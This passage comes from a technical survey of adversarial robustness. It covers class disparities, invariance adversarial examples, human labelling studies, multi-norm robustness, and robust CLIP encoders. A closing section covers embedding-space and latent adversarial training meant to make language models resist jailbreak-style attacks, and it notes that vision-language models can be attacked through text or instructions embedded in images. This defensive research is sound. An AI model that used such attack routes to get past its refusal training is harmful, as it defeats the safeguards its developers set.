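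Other methods change which images the attack perturbs. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that an 18-layer network classified correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations on these images hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images made the network much less robust. Some of the clean accuracy usually lost in adversarial training thus seems to be lost without any gain in robustness. Dong, Liu and Shang similarly found that dropping many of the hardest images barely lowers the best robust accuracy.

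### Differences between classes

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu and colleagues report that a PGD-trained 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 93% clean accuracy and 67% PGD accuracy on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats. Class imbalance can't explain the gap, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class.

A one-dimensional example shows how robust training can widen such differences. Suppose one class has scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the other has scores with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, and a single threshold separates them. The threshold with the lowest average clean error is $-0.34$, which misclassifies 12% of the wide class and 5% of the narrow one. If an attacker can move each score by 1, the threshold with the lowest robust error is 0.24. The clean errors are then 19% and 1%, and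 the robust errors are 35% and 11%. The average clean error rises by less than 2 points, but the whole increase comes from the class that was already harder, while the other class becomes more accurate.

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes another study that found similar differences between classes in adversarially trained models. Adjusting each class's weight in the loss during training worsened overall performance.

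## Limits of the norm ball as a model of attack

Robust accuracy measures reliability well only if the norm ball contains the changes that matter in practice and no change in the ball alters what the image shows, but neither condition fully holds.

### Changes that alter the true label

An attacker can change what an image shows without changing the network's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the result an invariance adversarial example. If $O(x)$ is the label that people give to $x$, it is an input $x^*$ with

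$$\|x^*-x\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x),$$

where people still recognise some class in $x^*$. In an ordinary adversarial example the prediction changes and the true label does not. Robust accuracy counts an invariance example as a success, because the network still gives the original label.

One of their examples is an MNIST "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 of its 784 pixels change, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 4.5. Brightening 600 background pixels by 0.2 is a larger change, with a length of 4.9, but it leaves the digit a 3. Any $\ell_2$ ball around the original image that includes the brightened 3 therefore also includes the 5, so a network that is robust over that ball must classify the 5 as a 3. A ball small enough to exclude the 5 also excludes the brightened 3, which the network may then misclassify.

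The same problem arises whenever the nearest input of another class is closer than some input of the same class. The flaw is in the training objective, since a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither of the two errors. Replacing the norm with a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always put inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would already solve the classification task, because it could classify any input by comparing it with one example per class.

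They tested for the problem on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, an automated search found a similar, slightly shifted or rotated image of another class and changed the original towards it within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At radius 0.3, the automated search changed the label of 21% of images and hand editing changed the label of 26%. At radius 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

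Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the images whose labels had changed. At radius 0.3, the ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of them, and a network trained with PGD at that radius did so on none. These percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen images at most, but agreement also fell as the training radius grew.

A certificate does not solve this problem. One network in the study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer for every image within the radius, and at this radius an attacker can usually change which digit people see.

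### How excessive robustness can generalise

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy model to explain how a network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set. The true label is the sign of $x_1=\pm\tfrac12$. A second feature, $x_2=\pm1$, has almost no correlation with the label in general, but matches it about 95% of the time in a curated dataset. On that dataset, a classifier that uses only $x_2$ has 95% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.99. An attacker can erase the label by changing $x_1$ by 0.5, which sets it to zero, or reverse the label by changing $x_1$ by 1. Neither change affects the classifier's output, since it doesn't use $x_1$.

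MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may contain many regularities of this kind. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but presumably not in handwriting generally. The test set comes from the same source, so testing on it can't reveal that a network relies on these regularities. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

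MNIST radii are unusually large. For photographs, the paper cites a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. These changes are three to four times the usual radii for the two datasets, so they don't show whether the benchmarks have this problem.

### A human study at the benchmark radius

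Bartoldson and colleagues looked for this problem on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images and got 44% of them right.

Assuming people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure. But the three raters also made mistakes on the clean versions. The study reports that their accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones. If that means percentage points, they correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they saw and 89% of the clean ones. The attack then accounts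 for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points of human error, and the rest comes from images that were already hard to recognise.

A stricter count gives a similar figure. The study treats an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, one of which was GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the network. These images make up nearly 3% of the test set, and the benchmark counts the network's answers on them as errors. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

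Three raters from one team are enough to show that the problem exists at the standard radius, but too few to establish its size. The number of images is large, so most of the uncertainty comes from the raters. They knew that the images had been attacked and had no special training with such small pictures, and the study did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. It also used images made to fool one network. Earlier work cited in the paper found that attacks on robust networks deceive people more than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may rise as networks improve. Nobody designed the changes to fool people, so human robust accuracy could be lower than the 90% figure.

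A classifier could in principle score 100% on CIFAR-10, although Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible. Images of different classes are far enough apart for some function to return the original label throughout the ball around every test image. But by human judgement, that function would mislabel the perturbed images that now show something else. A sensible target is therefore somewhat below 100%, perhaps around 93% if the stricter count is right.

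Invalid images explain only part of the current shortfall. The raters could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, so the network makes real errors on about 19% of the test set. Excluding the invalid images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### Robustness in other norms

The ball also leaves out most of the ways an image can change. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 contains every $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ change only up to a radius of 0.031, because an attacker may put the whole change into a single pixel value. Common test radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, which are about 16 and 380 times larger. The $\ell_\infty$ objective does not require robustness at those radii, so any that exists must come from what the network happened to learn.

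Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, measured how much carries over. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it at radii of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. The last column is the share of images that survived every attack:

| Training attack | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All |
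|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| One attack that mixes norms | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

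Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gave nearly as much robustness to $\ell_2$ changes as training against $\ell_2$ changes directly, but it gave little robustness to $\ell_1$ changes. The network trained only against $\ell_1$ changes was reasonably robust to the attack used in its training but failed against attacks that use no gradients. The most successful training method computes a step for each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, it lowered accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks by less than 3 points and tripled accuracy against all the attacks together.

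The shape of the $\ell_1$ ball may explain the weak transfer. A change of $\ell_1$ norm 12 can be spread evenly over all 3,072 values, moving each by 0.004 and staying well inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, or it can turn 12 values from black to full brightness. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much this concentration matters by limiting the change to any one value while keeping the total fixed. Against ordinary networks, attacks with limits of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their success, so these networks are also vulnerable to faint, spread-out changes.

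The result was different for two transformers with $\ell_\infty$ training, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The stronger of the two attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every limit tested. This would be expected if the training had removed the spread-out weaknesses and left the concentrated ones. At an $\ell_1$ radius of 20 on ImageNet, that attack fooled the robust transformer on 20.8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary 50-layer network. The architectures differ, and a second attack fooled the transformer on only 6.0%, so the results from Shirian and colleagues are only a rough measure of the benefit.

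### Why one norm can exclude another

Robustness to different norms can conflict even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this for the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong value, $x_1$, and many weak ones. A small $\ell_\infty$ attack can reverse the weak values but barely affects $x_1$, while an $\ell_1$ attack of radius 2 can reverse $x_1$ but barely affects the sum of the weak values.

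Suppose the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses $x_1$ in examples of class $+1$. Their strong value, $x_1$, now usually indicates $-1$, while their weak values still indicate $+1$. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts the weak values in examples of class $-1$, those examples have the same distribution. A classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

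The conflict is less complete for photographs, as the network with 47.0% accuracy against all attacks shows. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 in $\ell_1$. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone gave 71.0% accuracy in that norm but only 16.4% against both norms. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised accuracy against both to 61.1%, still 5 points below what would be possible if robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the other. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so broadening the threat model also increased the robust generalisation gap.

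Recent methods have made modest progress. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and reports 18.2% accuracy against all three norms on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for the mixed-norm method of Maini and colleagues. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that accuracy in the worst norm, consistently $\ell_1$, was on average 23.5 points below accuracy in $\ell_\infty$.

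### Scale, architecture and larger radii

Larger networks and datasets have improved robustness in norms that training did not cover. The table compares networks trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet. Some of the figures come from Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, and the others from Wang and colleagues, whose AdvXL network trained on over a billion web images:

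| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Small transformer, convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, largest | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

AdvXL improved on the previous best networks by about as much in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ as in $\ell_\infty$. This is good evidence that $\ell_\infty$ training on more data does more than improve the fit to the training attack. AdvXL's $\ell_1$ accuracy is still 24 points lower than its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, though that gap depends on the radii.

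Architecture also affects robustness differently across norms, so a ranking of models by robust accuracy in one norm can be wrong for another. A convolutional stem reduces the size of the image over several layers at the start of the network instead of in one. In the small transformer, it added 4 points of robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but 12 or 13 points in the other norms. With this stem, the small transformer beats ConvNeXt-B under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, although it is almost 8 points worse under $\ell_\infty$.

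Robustness does not extend reliably to larger radii in the same norm either. On MNIST, a network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Tramèr and Boneh found that such networks learn filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold, and this defence can fail abruptly once a change crosses the threshold. Excessive invariance extends to larger radii more easily than robustness does. Tramèr and colleagues found that training at 0.2 already made networks worse than ordinary ones on images that had been changed by 0.3 or more in ways that altered their correct labels.

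### Rotations, weather and stickers

Many changes that leave the label intact are large in any norm. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes values along a sharp black and white edge by 1, about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Halving the contrast around mid-grey changes a white pixel by 64/255.

Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. When the attacker could choose the worst combination, $\ell_\infty$ training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 5.9% to about 9%. Training on both $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-and-shift attacks gave 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either kind on each image, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Testing attacks separately can therefore miss a network's weakness to their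 combinations.

Adversarial training helps with only some natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, which have no attacker behind them. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that it improved accuracy on corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise. It lowered accuracy on those that mainly affect broad areas of the image, such as fog and reduced contrast, so a network with higher robust accuracy may be less reliable in bad weather.

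A physical patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change a small area of an image by any amount. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 values and can have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.7 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 75. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that PGD training and randomised smoothing gave very limited protection against such attacks. Training against rectangles placed on the image worked much better, which suggests the choice of threat model was the main obstacle.

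Developers can't list in advance every change an attacker might make to an input. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of ImageNet attacks that were not used to train the defences, including four new ones. The defences of the time gave little robustness to these attacks.

### Image encoders in vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder to turn the picture into vectors for a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied adversarial training to this encoder alone. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, training minimises

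$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The objective needs no labels. It keeps the new encoder's vectors for both clean and attacked images close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean images. Because the vectors for clean images stay close to the originals, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues used radii of 2/255 and 4/255. The new encoders made vision-language models much more robust to small image perturbations, but the models performed somewhat worse on clean images.

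A robust encoder also helps protect the larger system, because the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder. If the encoder's vectors barely change, the answer is unlikely to change. This protects only against small changes to the picture. An attacker can still use the text input, or put readable instructions in the image, which is not a small change under any norm limit.

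### Norm balls inside language models

Text has no equivalent of a faint pixel change, because a word is either replaced or not. Searching over words during training is also slow. But a language model first converts each piece of text into a vector, called its embedding, and training can perturb these vectors $e$ directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(e+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

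where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th vector and $y$ is the desired response, such as a refusal of a harmful request. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that this also made models more robust to attacks made of real text, with far less computation than training on such attacks.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden values in later layers instead of the inputs, because a harmful behaviour may be easier to trigger there than through any input developers know how to find. Casper and colleagues (2024) tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. It usually gave better robustness to new attacks and better performance on clean data than perturbing the inputs.

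These results are encouraging because the test attacks lay outside the training ball, but they don't give a guarantee for text. Most points in a ball around an embedding correspond to no text, and a reworded request can change every vector by far more than the radius. The ball can also be too large in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. If a harmless request lies close to a harmful one in this space, training the model to refuse throughout the ball teaches it to refuse both.

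### The claims that a robust accuracy supports

A score of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 means that, for this share of the CIFAR-10 test images, the network's prediction was correct and four particular attacks found no permitted change that altered it. Showing that no such change exists would require certificates. Because the test set has 10,000 images, the same attacks should give a score within about a point of this on new images from the same source. The score can also be compared fairly with another network's score on the same test, provided that neither network masks its gradients.

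The score doesn't give the chance that a real attack will fail, because a real attacker can often choose an image instead of having to use whichever comes next. If each of ten independently drawn images has a 26% chance of being vulnerable, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is. Robustness can also vary greatly between classes, so an average over ten classes is a poor guide to the class that matters in a particular use.

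A claim about a deployed system requires showing that the ball covers the changes an attacker or the environment can make, that those changes do not alter the correct answer, and that the inputs resemble the test set. Higher robust accuracy is not evidence for any of these.
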